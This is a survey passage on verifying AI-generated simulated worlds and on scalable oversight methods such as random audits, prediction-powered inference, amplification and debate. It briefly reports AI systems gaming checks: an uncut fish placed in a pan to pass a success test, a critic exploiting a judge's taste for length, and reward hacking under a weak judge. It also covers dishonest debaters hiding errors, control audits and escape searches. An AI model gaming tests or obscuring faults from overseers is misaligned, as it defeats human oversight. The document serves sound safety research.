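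*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo et al., 2026), a survey of programs that AI systems write for robots, describes an early example called GenSim. In GenSim, GPT-4 writes code for tasks that a simulated robot can practice. GenSim checks the code's syntax, runs it, and tests whether the robot achieves every subgoal. A language model then votes three times on the result, and a person does the final check.

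The survey distinguishes three questions that such checks can answer, each harder than the last: whether the world runs, whether a robot can complete the task, and whether completing it means what the designers intended. Checking only whether the code runs can miss differences between generators. In a comparison of GenSim's successor, GenSim2, with another generator, RoboGen, 94 per cent of each system's basic tasks ran without errors, but a robot solved 78 per cent of GenSim2's and 58 per cent of RoboGen's.

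### What rules and a single model pass miss

The best measurements of what each step adds come from simulated websites. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to generate 500 websites for training agents that use a browser, including sites for shops, banks and government offices. Each site had 15 to 30 pages, a database and a set of tasks. The sites had an average of 12.4 defects each, including dead links, placeholder text and conflicting facts about the same item on different pages. Defects that removed a necessary button or step were rarer, but they were the most likely to make a task impossible.

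The researchers then applied six treatments to the same sites. They counted a task as feasible if they found at least one sequence of actions within a length limit that completed it. They also had people attempt tasks.

| Treatment | Task-blocking defects left per site | Feasible tasks | Tasks people completed | Minutes per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 48.6% | 36.9% | – |
| Rule checks | 4.1 | 53.2% | 27.2% | 0.5 |
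| One pass by GPT-4 | 2.7 | 70.4% | 54.3% | 12 |
| Five model passes and a majority vote | 2.1 | 79.6% | 69.1% | 35 |
| A general-purpose team of AI agents | 1.6 | 88.7% | 89.2% | 28 |
| The researchers' full method | 0.7 | 94.8% | 91.4% | 18 |

The rules tested whether every page was reachable, every link worked and every page matched the database. Running them takes half a minute, but most faults that block a task don't break rules of this kind. For example, a bank's transfer page can load correctly and show the right balance but have no button for confirming the transfer. Zhang and colleagues report that people completed fewer tasks after the rule checks than before them, but don't explain why. One possible explanation is that a repair can satisfy a rule and still be wrong, for example by pointing a dead link at an existing page unrelated to the task.

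A single pass by GPT-4, with one prompt asking it to look for every kind of defect, halved the total number of defects but left more than half of those that block a task. The full method uses separate checkers for links, content, consistency and feasibility, and repairs faults that cause others first. After three rounds, 90.7 per cent of the tasks were feasible, and further rounds added little. Removing only the feasibility checker lowered the final share of feasible tasks from 94.8 to 75.6 per cent. Agents trained on sites produced without that checker completed 38.5 per cent of tasks on unfamiliar sites, compared with 58.7 per cent for agents trained on sites from the full method.

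The 94.8 per cent figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the method repairs a site until its tasks are feasible by the same definition. The share of tasks that people completed, 91.4 per cent, is a more independent measure. Even at 94.8 per cent, about 350 of the original 6,842 tasks would remain impossible.

Some faults appear only once a site is in use. When an agent places an order or edits a profile, a model proposes how the database should change, and a validator rejects any change that breaks the site's rules. Without the validator, the share of updates that broke a rule rose from 2.8 to 14.3 per cent, but the share of feasible tasks hardly changed. An inspection before the site opened would have shown little difference between the versions with and without the validator.

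### One world's way through a gate

*Awomo-SimDataEngine* (Awomo-PhysicalRSI Team, 2026) describes one of the more elaborate systems for generating simulated worlds, which builds rooms and houses where simulated robots produce examples for training real ones. A user might ask for a kitchen where a robot has to put a mug into a microwave.

A language model first turns the request into a plan of the room, a list of objects and the relations between them. Some objects, such as a mug, can come from a library of existing models. A microwave needs a door that opens, so a separate module works out its parts and joints from a picture, then generates and assembles them. A physics simulator then moves the door, and a model checks the video for a hinge in the wrong place or a door that cuts through the casing. If the microwave can't pass this check, the system rejects it rather than accepting one with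 a door that doesn't open.

Other routines put the objects in position and test whether they overlap or fall. The last step packages the world and loads it into the simulator. By then the system has collected five kinds of evidence:

- semantic, such as whether the object on the counter is a mug,
- geometric, such as whether its shape and size are usable,
- physical, such as whether it stays where it is,
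- visual, meaning how the scene looks, and
- export, meaning whether the finished package loads and its coordinates agree.

A serious failure in any of the five can block acceptance, however good the kitchen looks. The formula for final acceptance is

accept = semantic ∧ geometric ∧ physical ∧ task ∧ export,

where ∧ means "and". It has no visual term. A model's opinion of how the scene looks can prompt a repair, but it can't outweigh a failed test of another kind. The task term requires a written goal and a test of success, so a kitchen without a task never becomes an accepted world.

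If the microwave's hinge is in the wrong place, the system reports the fault to the module that made the joints and leaves the rest of the kitchen unchanged. It then repeats every check that depended on the microwave, because the corrected door may now hit the mug. Each part of the world has a limited number of repair attempts, and the request fails when they run out. The system may drop an optional object to finish, but it records this as a shortcoming, and the original requirement remains unmet.

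Acceptance doesn't guarantee that the robot will succeed. A scripted robot attempts the task in the accepted kitchen, and the system keeps only successful attempts as training examples. If the kitchen causes a failure, it goes back for repair and has to pass the whole gate again.

In 179 rooms built from text descriptions, the system's physical tests detected no collisions and found every object stable. But only 73.1 per cent of the relations between objects and 76.8 per cent of the objects' attributes matched the descriptions. A mug that stands securely next to the microwave passes the physical tests even if the user wanted it inside. In a test with correct part shapes supplied, the system reported success in assembling every object, but 13.33 per cent of the joints were of the wrong type, such as one that makes a door slide instead of swing.

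*Awomo-SimDataEngine* does not report how many of the worlds that enter this process are accepted, or how often the gate is wrong. It acknowledges that the checks can miss errors or attribute them to the wrong module.

### What a trial solution proves

If a robot succeeds in putting the mug into the microwave, that proves the task is possible, as long as the program that detects success is correct. A failed attempt proves much less, because the task may be impossible or the robot may be incompetent.

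Rejecting every task that the solver fails also removes a disproportionate share of the hard tasks, which are the most worth practising. Suppose a generator produces 500 easy tasks and 500 hard ones, all of them possible, and the solver completes 90 per cent of the easy tasks and 30 per cent of the hard ones. The developers keep 450 easy tasks and 150 hard ones, so the share of hard tasks falls from a half to a quarter. *Awomo-SimDataEngine* has this limit because its training examples cover only what its scripted robots can do. Robots trained on its best mixture of data improved by 31.66 percentage points on tests with new goals, but by only 1.99 points on long sequences of actions.

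The program that detects success is often the weakest part. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of failed attempts by robot-controlling programs, which found that about a quarter involved a success condition that the instructions never mentioned or that contradicted them. Success checks can also reward the wrong behavior. RoboGen once generated a reward for folding a chair that encouraged the robot to unfold it, so a robot could have earned a high score for doing the wrong thing even though the simulated world ran perfectly.

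Models that judge from images don't yet make up for the missing human review. In a test of thirteen detectors that judged from images whether a robot had succeeded, the best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5.

A more promising approach is to have an agent try to break the simulated world. Gym-Anything for Robotics, another system in the survey, has one set of agents build simulations and a separate set audit them over three rounds. One auditor tries to break each simulation using only actions the robot is allowed to take, and it found a real defect in about three quarters of the 25 simulations. The system also requires success tests to be calculated from the simulation's physical state, with no model as judge. In a fish-filleting task, a model tried to pass by putting the whole uncut fish into the pan, which would have worked if the test checked only for the fish's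 frame, but it received no reward.

### Small human audits

Human review is usually the last step, and reviewers don't always agree. In a test on 30 tasks from GenSim, three reviewers approved 80, 63 and 41 per cent of the tasks. A developer who used only the first reviewer would have reported almost twice the success rate of one who used only the third. Reviewing more tasks would not remove a disagreement this large, because it comes from different standards rather than chance.

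A manual review of 155 RoboGen tasks found 13 failures in the scene and 6 in the supervision, meaning the guidance from which the robot learns, such as its reward. If no task had both kinds of failure, 136 tasks (88 per cent) had neither. In another comparison, a robot solved only 58 per cent of RoboGen's tasks. The two findings are compatible because the reviewers checked whether each task was put together properly, and a robot can fail at a task that is. The RoboGen paper lists checking the learned skills themselves, on a large scale, as an open problem.

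Developers can also measure whether training in simulated worlds helps, instead of judging each world. Choi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds*, generated 100 scenes for a robot that picks up objects and puts them on other objects. Their software used GPT-4o to design the scenes and to discard physically implausible ones. Training in the scenes raised the robot's success rate from 9.7 to 79.8 per cent in simulation, and from 21.7 to 75 per cent in 240 trials with a real robot arm. Training on 50 scenes instead of one raised success in unfamiliar scenes by 24.7 percentage points.

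This is the most practical evidence that generated worlds can be good enough, because it includes real objects on real tables. But it measures the 100 scenes only as a group. If ten of them had been impossible, the robot would have learned nothing from those ten and could still have improved a great deal in the other 90. A developer who wants to use the scenes as a test would need to know which ones were impossible.

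The figures in this field look similar and measure different things:

| Worlds | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Websites before any check | 48.6% | Tasks for which researchers found a sequence of actions that works |
| GenSim2 tasks | 94% and 78% | Tasks that ran without errors, and tasks that a robot solved |
| GenSim tasks | 41% to 80% | Tasks that three different people approved |
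| RoboGen tasks | 19 failures in 155 tasks | Faults that people found in scenes and supervision |
| Awomo rooms | 0% and 73.1% | Collisions, and requested relations between objects that were present |
| Gym-Anything simulations | About three quarters of 25 | Simulations in which an attacking agent found a defect |

None of these figures fully measures the rate of false acceptance, because nobody checked whether fully informed overseers would have accepted the same worlds. POSEIDON's audit, which found 27 of 600 environments doubtful, comes closest.

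### Memphis: a city in which every technician is on time

All the checks so far look at one world or one object at a time. A recent experiment shows what they can miss.

In October 2026, Ahmed and Khalil had the AI model GPT-6.1 Sol manage two human workers in Cairo by chat (*Memphis*, 2026). The model had five shifts and 7,000 Egyptian pounds to have them build as many desk lamps as possible from parts. The workers built two lamps. Ahmed and Khalil then used the record to make Memphis, a simulation of the first two shifts in which other AI agents could attempt the same job.

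Their first version was ordinary rule-based software. Each audit found another situation that the rules didn't cover, such as a worker who kept searching a district after the agent had told him to stop, and the fixes sometimes broke something else. They replaced most of the software with a language model, also GPT-6.1 Sol, which plays the workers, the shops and the city. A small program keeps the time and the accounts.

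The language model also filled gaps inconsistently from one run to the next. In one early trial, workers with no internet access couldn't find the client's street, so 14 completed lamps went undelivered, but in another run they found it easily. The model also made success too easy, letting an agent succeed with an untested design made of light strips taped inside cardboard tubes. When left to generate the workers' mistakes, it produced only trivial ones.

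Ahmed and Khalil responded by deciding as much as possible in advance. A file of facts lists 23 businesses that the real workers or their manager had dealt with, including their stock, their prices and what their staff said. For things nobody had observed, such as the stock of other shops, the researchers drew values at random from plausible ranges before each trial. The small program also generates worker mistakes of random kinds at random times, at roughly the rate the researchers had counted in Cairo.

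They then had a separate model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit every trial. It read everything the simulator had received and produced, and looked for errors that had changed the number of lamps. In the final round of ten trials, it judged seven fair, two mostly fair and one partly fair. A person who reviewed four of these audits agreed with three of the verdicts and accepted 13 of the 19 findings without reservation.

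By the standards of the field this is a careful check, and the simulation passed it. Ahmed and Khalil then counted how often things went wrong across all ten trials and compared the counts with Cairo:

| Setback | In Cairo | In the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| A long car ride takes longer than the app predicted | 4 of 6 | 44 of 44 |
| A worker's first request for an item fails | About 12 of 19 | 289 of 348 |
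| A technician or shop misses a promised time for wiring | 3 of 5 | 6 of 26 |

A late ride in Cairo is not unusual, so an auditor who reads about one has no reason to object. The auditor would have to read about all 44 rides to notice that the simulated traffic makes every one late.

All of the technicians' six missed promises came from a single shop, which withdrew its offer to do the wiring. The technicians who did the work kept all 20 of their promised times. The error was in the file of facts, where only one technician in the whole city was ever late, and he did none of the wiring. Each simulated technician did exactly what his entry said, and the auditor's job was to compare the trial with the file, so no audit of a single trial could have flagged the error.

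No single trial contained enough evidence of the fault, because the evidence was spread across all ten. If technicians miss a promised time with probability 0.6, as the Cairo count suggests, one punctual technician is unremarkable, and the probability of two in the same trial is 0.16. The probability of twenty in a row is 0.4^20, or about one in 90 million, if the delays are independent. Five cases are too few to establish the figure of 0.6, but even at 0.27, the low end of the researchers' 90 per cent interval for the real rate, the probability of twenty in a row is only about one in 540.

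How much the fault matters depends on how long the missing delays would have been. With a page of hints about where to buy parts and who could wire them, GPT-6.1 Sol delivered an average of 9.2 lamps per trial. Replaying these trials with technicians who were late as often as the real ones showed that delays of 30 to 60 minutes, like those in Cairo, would have reduced that average by only about 0.04 lamps, because the agents had ordered the wiring days ahead. Delays of about two hours on the day of collection would have reduced it by between 1.2 and 2.3 lamps.

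A world can therefore be wrong even though every object in it passes review. Each of the town's 400 postmen might be believable individually, but it is not believable that none of them ever falls ill. An agent trained there would learn not to allow for illness, and reviewing the postmen one by one would not reveal the problem.

Overseers can look for such faults by comparing rates across the whole collection with real rates, but they have to choose which rates to compare. Ahmed and Khalil compared eight. The simulated rate of missed promises was lower than the real one, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped, so the simulation passed on that measure. The fault became clear only when they separated the shop that withdrew its offer from the technicians who did the work. Overseers can divide a world in many ways, such as by person, district or hour of the day, and a fault may be visible in only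 one of them.

Real data are also scarce. Ahmed and Khalil estimate that measuring the technicians' true rate to within ten percentage points would take about 65 promises, or 13 more experiments like the one in Cairo. When a generator invents a kind of world nobody has observed, there are no real rates to compare it with.

### Worlds with no code to test

A checker can read the rule that moves an object in a world made of code, but not in a world that a neural network simulates, as in Memphis. The network produces each event when it is needed, so evidence that it does this correctly has to come from its behaviour. Some kinds of evidence are stronger than others and support more ambitious uses.

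The weakest evidence for approving a simulated world is that it looks right. In Video2World, a test described by Li and colleagues, AI agents watch a video and write a simulator of the scene. The agent whose objects had the most accurate shapes wasn't the one whose simulators completed the most tasks. These simulators are made of code, but appearance is at least as weak a form of evidence when the world comes from a network trained to produce convincing pictures.

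A better sign is that the world stays consistent with itself and with the facts it was given. The audits of Memphis tested this and found lapses. In one trial, a technician refused more work three times although the file showed he had room for it. The auditor estimated a chance of about 45 per cent that this reduced the number of lamps. The researchers later found a likely cause: the simulator's notes recorded events but not the rules for each shop, so the simulator sometimes treated its own earlier inventions as facts.

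Agreement between simulated and real rates is even stronger evidence, because it can expose errors in the facts themselves. But it covers only situations that somebody has observed. Agents in Memphis rely on the researchers' guesses when they visit a shop that the real workers never entered. Ahmed and Khalil found that 67 to 75 per cent of the simulator's log entries that named a business named only businesses that the workers or their manager had really dealt with, depending on whether the agent had the hints. The researchers say that even these figures overstate how much of the simulation is based on observation, and that none of their checks measures the error in the part that is not.

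The strongest evidence would be that results in the simulation predict results in reality. Memphis can be compared with only one real attempt, in Cairo, where the workers had finished no lamps by the end of the second shift. In the five simulated trials without hints, GPT-6.1 Sol delivered 4, 0, 0, 1 and 0 lamps. The real result is compatible with these, but the real manager used a higher reasoning setting and expected three more shifts, and one case can't establish a pattern. Ahmed and Khalil say that nothing yet shows whether an agent that does well in Memphis would manage real people well.

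They also prove a limit on how far the two can differ. Let ε be the simulator's error at one step, defined as the largest difference between the real and simulated probabilities of any event that might come next. If R is the highest possible score, then the agent's expected scores in reality and in the simulation differ by at most

R × (the sum of the expected values of ε over all steps),

where the expectation is over the situations the agent would reach in reality. Small errors add up quickly. With 200 steps and an average error of 1 per cent, the limit is 2R, which excludes nothing, because two scores between 0 and R can't differ by more than R. To keep the difference below a tenth of R, the average error would have to be below 0.05 per cent. Nobody has measured the errors in Memphis, so the formula yields no figure for it.

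The formula is still useful in practice because errors count only in situations that the agent reaches. A simulator can be quite wrong about districts that no agent visits. Approval of a learned world therefore applies only to particular agents. Claude Opus 5.5 spent more of its trials than GPT-6.1 Sol among businesses that the real workers had never dealt with, so its scores probably depend more on the simulator's guesses. An agent also reaches new situations as it improves during training, so Ahmed and Khalil expect that a simulator used for training would need new attempts in the real world to keep up.

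### Harm is outside these tests

Every result in this section concerns worlds that are broken or misleading. The four kinds of defect in the websites concern structure, content, consistency and feasibility. When a robot fails in an Awomo kitchen, the system can attribute the failure to the task description, a missing capability of an object, the geometry, the physics, the starting position or the robot's controller. Neither list includes an agent that could harm people outside the simulation or a being that could suffer. A site on which 94.8 per cent of the tasks are feasible may still teach an agent to commit fraud.

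The methods don't transfer easily either. Testing a world with a trial solution means running the world before anyone has accepted it, which overseers want to avoid if the run itself may do harm. Repair works by trying again until the tests pass, which would give a dangerous agent many attempts. The agent that attacks simulations in Gym-Anything is the closest thing to a test for danger. A similar agent could search a sealed environment for a way out before a more capable agent is placed there, though a weaker agent's failure to find one would be limited evidence that none exists.

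Memphis includes precautions against harm to people in the real Cairo. The agent's computer can connect only to the simulator and to the service that runs the model. The two workers in Cairo could refuse any request that was dangerous or illegal, and either of them could stop the project. Afterwards, they agreed in writing that their messages could be used to build the simulation. The auditor did not check whether the simulated workers could be wronged, and no one has a test for this.

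## How can limited human judgement be made to reach further?

Suppose a learned evaluator has judged the whole town and accepted 900,000 of its 1,000,000 objects. The overseers have 3,000 reviews left. They can choose carefully which objects to review, use AI systems to help them judge objects too complicated for one person, or review the process that makes the objects instead of the objects.

### Random audits and doubtful cases

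In a random audit, every accepted object is equally likely to be reviewed. If the overseers audit 3,000 accepted objects and find none bad, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 0.1 per cent on the share that are bad, so up to about 900 of the 900,000 accepted objects could still be bad.

This audit provides no information about the 100,000 rejected objects. Moving 300 of the reviews to that group raises the upper bound on bad accepted objects only from 900 to 1,000. If 60 of the 300 rejected objects turn out to be good, the overseers can estimate that the evaluator wrongly rejected about 20,000, give or take 4,500.

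Random audits measure error rates well but find few faults. Suppose the evaluator accepts 900,000 objects, of which 900 are bad. The 30,000 objects it accepted with the least confidence include 600 of the bad ones, and the other 870,000 include the remaining 300. Reviewing 3,000 objects chosen at random from everything accepted would find three bad ones on average, while reviewing 3,000 from the low-confidence group would find about 60.

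But the overseers couldn't treat the second result as the rate for the whole town. Sixty in 3,000 is 2 per cent, which would suggest 18,000 bad objects, 20 times the true number. They would also learn nothing about the 300 bad objects that the evaluator accepted confidently.

Weighting the results solves the first problem and reduces the second. If the overseers draw 1,500 objects at random from each group, each doubtful object they review represents 20 objects and each confidently accepted one represents 580. Adding up these weights for the bad objects they find gives an estimate of the total number of bad objects that is right on average. They would find about 30 bad objects, compared with three in the purely random audit, and the estimate would typically be off by about 430 objects rather than 520. Most of the remaining error comes from the confident group, where each bad object found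 adds 580 to the estimate. The method works however the objects are selected, as long as the overseers know each object's chance of selection and no chance is zero.

The overseers can also choose which objects to review by how much harm they could do. If a program finds 800 accepted residents whose code contains network instructions, people can review all 800 and use the other 2,200 reviews to audit the rest of the town. The limit on bad objects in the rest of the town rises to about 1,230, but none of those objects can send an email.

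### Combining machine and human verdicts

To estimate how common a fault is, overseers can also use the evaluator's verdicts on objects that nobody has reviewed. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a way to do this without assuming that the evaluator is accurate. In the version that *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) sets out, the estimate is

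λ × (average machine verdict on unreviewed objects) + average of (human verdict − λ × machine verdict) on reviewed objects.

The first term uses a very large number of machine verdicts. The second corrects them by measuring how far they differ from people's verdicts on the reviewed sample. λ sets how much the machine's verdicts count.

For example, the overseers may want to know what share of the town is too dull to be useful for training. An evaluator marks 12 per cent of the unreviewed objects as dull. On a random sample of 3,000 objects, it marks 11 per cent and people mark 15 per cent. With λ = 1, the full difference of 4 percentage points is added to the 12 per cent, giving an estimate of 16 per cent. If the evaluator missed dull objects making up 5 per cent of the sample and wrongly marked another 1 per cent as dull, the standard error is about 0.44 percentage points, compared with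 0.65 for the human verdicts alone. Without the evaluator, the overseers would have needed about 6,500 human reviews to reach the same standard error.

For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the evaluator is biased, but it may be imprecise. *PPI++* (2023) points out that with inaccurate predictions, the original method can give wider confidence intervals than human labels alone. Its method chooses λ automatically to prevent this. If the evaluator is useless, the best λ is zero, and the estimate uses only the human verdicts.

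The correction must also use labels that did not train the evaluator, because an evaluator usually makes fewer mistakes on its training examples than on new ones. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic, 2023) addresses the case where the same few labels must be used for both training and correction. The method trains several versions of the evaluator on different subsets of the labels and corrects each version with the labels left out of its training. This gives more precise results than permanently setting some labels aside for correction.

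None of this lowers the limit of 900 bad objects. The evaluator gave all 900,000 accepted objects the same verdict, so its verdicts don't show which are bad, and the formula reduces to the estimate from the human audit alone. A second evaluator might help if it scored bad objects differently from good ones, but the overseers couldn't check whether it does because they found no bad objects in their sample.

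### Judges that pass on doubtful cases

Another approach is to use a machine's verdict only when people would probably agree with it. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a system that does this with a stated guarantee. The user chooses an acceptable rate of disagreement, α, and a chance, δ, that the guarantee fails. The system then looks for a confidence threshold, λ (unrelated to the λ above), such that

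P(judge agrees with people, given that its confidence is at least λ) ≥ 1 − α

holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

The system finds the threshold using a few hundred cases that people have already judged. It starts with a very high threshold, so that only the most confident verdicts count, and calculates an upper limit on the rate of disagreement. It then lowers the threshold step by step and stops before the limit exceeds α.

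Language models tend to overestimate how often people will agree with them. Jung and colleagues therefore have the model imitate five human annotators, each from five examples of that person's choices. Confidence is high when the five imitations agree. With GPT-4 as the judge, this halved the average gap between the model's confidence and how often people actually agreed with it.

One system starts with a small, cheap model and passes a case to a stronger model when the first isn't confident enough. If the strongest model isn't confident either, the system gives no verdict. Researchers tested it on choosing the better of two summaries, using 500 human judgements to set the confidence thresholds and aiming for 90 per cent agreement with humans. The system reached this target in 90.8 per cent of 1,000 random divisions of the data, and it gave a verdict on 55.7 per cent of the cases. GPT-4 never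 reached the target when it judged every case. When the researchers accepted only the verdicts for which GPT-4 reported at least 90 per cent confidence, it reached the target 42 per cent of the time.

Overseers could review the cases that the system leaves undecided, but there may be far too many. At the same coverage, the town would have 443,000 undecided objects, and overseers could review only 3,000. Agreement of 90 per cent is also too low for dangerous objects, since it allows 55,700 disagreements among the objects the system judges. A guarantee of 99.9 per cent agreement, with the same 10 per cent chance of failure, would take at least 2,300 confident verdicts without one disagreement. Even then, the guarantee would cover only agreement with human verdicts, including cases where people and the system miss the same fault.

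### Breaking one object into smaller questions

Some objects are too complicated for a single review. Suppose the town's post office runs on 200,000 lines of code, and the overseers want to know whether it can send a message outside the town without permission. A person reading a line every five seconds would need about 280 hours and might still miss how two distant parts of the code work together.

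OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), by Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposes a method for tasks like this. It assumes people can answer very small questions and can divide a large question into smaller ones, even if they can't answer the large one directly. In *amplification*, people first answer questions about short pieces of the program, say 20 lines each, and a model learns from their answers. A person then answers a question about 200 lines by dividing it into ten parts, asking the model about each, and combining the replies. These answers train the model to judge 200 lines by itself. Three more rounds extend it to 2,000, 20,000 and finally 200,000 lines, and no one has to consider more than about ten answers at once.

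*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a person who answers questions with the help of a model, M. Training M to imitate Amp(M) improves M, which in turn improves Amp(M). If the imitation were perfect and the process continued forever, the model would give the same answers as an enormous tree of people consulting one another.

A fault may lie in how pieces interact, so checking each piece separately can miss it. In OpenAI's example, someone defending a computer network has to consider attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The post office's program has 10,000 pieces of 20 lines, which make about 50 million pairs, so somebody has to know which interactions to ask about. Hubinger raises the related doubt that some problems may need a flash of insight that no tree of small questions can reproduce.

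OpenAI's experiments covered five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path between two points, with an algorithm in place of the human. The models did about as well as models that learned from the correct answers. The experiments showed that the training procedure can work when the problem divides neatly, but did not test whether people can divide a problem like the post office.

*Recursive reward modelling*, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses learned evaluators instead. The overseers first train assistants for tasks they can judge, such as summarising one part of the program or listing every place where it handles addresses. They then use these assistants to help judge the whole post office, and their verdicts train an evaluator for post offices. That evaluator can help train better assistants, which help people judge something harder. The weakness is that mistakes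 can carry over from one round to the next. If an assistant has learned to write summaries that please people but leave out awkward details, the overseers will judge the post office from those summaries, and their mistaken verdicts will train the next evaluator.

### Debate

In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one, because the opponent has a reason to find its flaws.

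*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a dispute over a large change to a program. In a similar dispute over the post office, one system might claim that the program is safe, and the other might reply that the function for calculating postage can contact an outside server. The first cites the documentation of a software library, which rules this out. The second answers that the installed version differs from the documentation. An overseer can settle the matter by checking the version number, without reading the other 200,000 lines.

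Debate saves effort because it follows only one line of disagreement. If each claim divides into ten smaller ones, four choices lead from the whole program to one of its 10,000 pieces. The debaters can also argue about a program before anybody runs it, which matters when running it could do harm. This advantage largely disappears for a character that a language model plays, because there is no separate program to argue about.

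### How well do weaker judges do?

The largest recent tests on people give debate some support. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 participants. Participants chose which of two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development was true, then chose again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. For comparison, some participants questioned a single AI that argued for one of the answers instead of reading a debate.

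| Judges and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, one AI arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, debate and a weighted vote among several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Individual people were still wrong in more than two fifths of the debates, when guessing would have made them wrong in half. That is far too often for deciding whether to admit dangerous objects. Their most confident verdicts after the debate were more reliable, so overseers could keep those and pass the rest to a larger panel. The models' results were mixed across the experiments, and the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. Adding more model judges did not significantly help. In panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than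 a minority with the wrong answer corrected it.

The way the debaters present their arguments also affects the verdict. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 369 people in which changes in style moved judgements by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

When models act as judges, the quality of the critic seems to matter most. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models judged whether stronger models' programs and puzzle solutions were correct. In three of five pairings, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the gain came from false acceptances, which fell by 7.3 to 10 points, while false rejections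 stayed about the same. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and debate made no difference. One critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests an easy check. Before relying on a critic, overseers can test it on objects whose correct verdict they already know. They can see whether the critic does better than the judge, and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims or only repeats them. Relying on a single adviser instead is risky. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judge models did better when an adviser argued for the right answer, but their accuracy fell sharply when it argued for the wrong one.

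Debate may also slow the over-optimisation that spoils learned evaluators. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems while a weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the solutions got worse. When the researchers trained the same model to act as a critic too, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The best accuracy was 72.6 per cent without the critic and 74.7 per cent with it. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap.

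The gain was small, and it depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic's replies grew longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless somebody restricts it. However, some real faults take more than 150 words to explain.

Oversight looks less promising when the system under review is much stronger than its overseer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often it would succeed across a gap of 400 points on the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players. At that gap, the stronger player should win about ten games in eleven. They considered chains of overseers in which each trusted system checks a somewhat stronger one. The estimated success rate was 51.7 per cent in a debate game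 but only 9.4 to 13.5 per cent in three others. One of those three games, with a 10 per cent success rate, involved finding harmful behaviour that a model had deliberately put into a program, which is close to the post office problem. The rates were lower still for stronger systems.

### Errors that neither debater can find

Debate has a more basic problem than poor judges. In tests with human debaters and judges, reported in *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They offered no solution in the post and warned that the problem might also limit amplification.

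*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes *obfuscated arguments*, in which a debater divides a claim into many smaller ones, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Suppose a system argues that the post office is safe because of 1,000 separate facts about its code. The honest critic is sure that something is wrong but can only guess where. If it has to name the false claim, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning the debate.

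The overseers could instead reject every argument with a part the critic can't check, but they would then lose many honest arguments. They also can't rely on asking for the whole argument in a form people can follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a calculation short enough for an AI to carry out may become impossibly long when someone writes out every step for a human reader.

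In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' *prover-estimator debate*, the prover, Alice, still divides her claim into smaller ones. The critic is now an estimator, Bob, who gives each smaller claim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then choose one of these claims and argue that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim.

If Bob suspects that one of the 1,000 claims is false but can't tell which, he can give each a 99.9 per cent probability of being true. Alice doesn't know which claim is false either, so she can't reliably choose one that Bob has misjudged. His probabilities are right if one claim in the thousand is false, and one false claim is enough to make her argument fail. Bob can therefore win without finding the error. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how developers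 might use this method to justify trusting an AI, notes that in earlier forms of debate an obfuscated argument like this could force a draw. The new rules are meant to make it a losing strategy.

An honest Alice can lose in the same way. Even if all 1,000 claims are true, she gains almost nothing by showing that one of them has a probability of 100 per cent rather than 99.9. Her argument is *unstable*, because tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts can overturn the conclusion. She needs a more stable argument, such as that every outgoing message passes through a single gate and that the gate is closed. If each claim is 99.9 per cent likely, the conclusion is at least 99.8 per cent likely.

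Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if it has a stable argument whose parts it can settle. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using a comparable amount of computation, whether or not the argument is stable. The method therefore errs towards rejection. It would reject a safe post office if nobody could find a stable argument for it, so designers have a reason to build post offices that are easier to argue for, such as ones with a single gate.

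These proofs are still new. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability wrongly. The theorem describes how the best players would behave, but training may not produce such players. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a post that introduced the method, Beth Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

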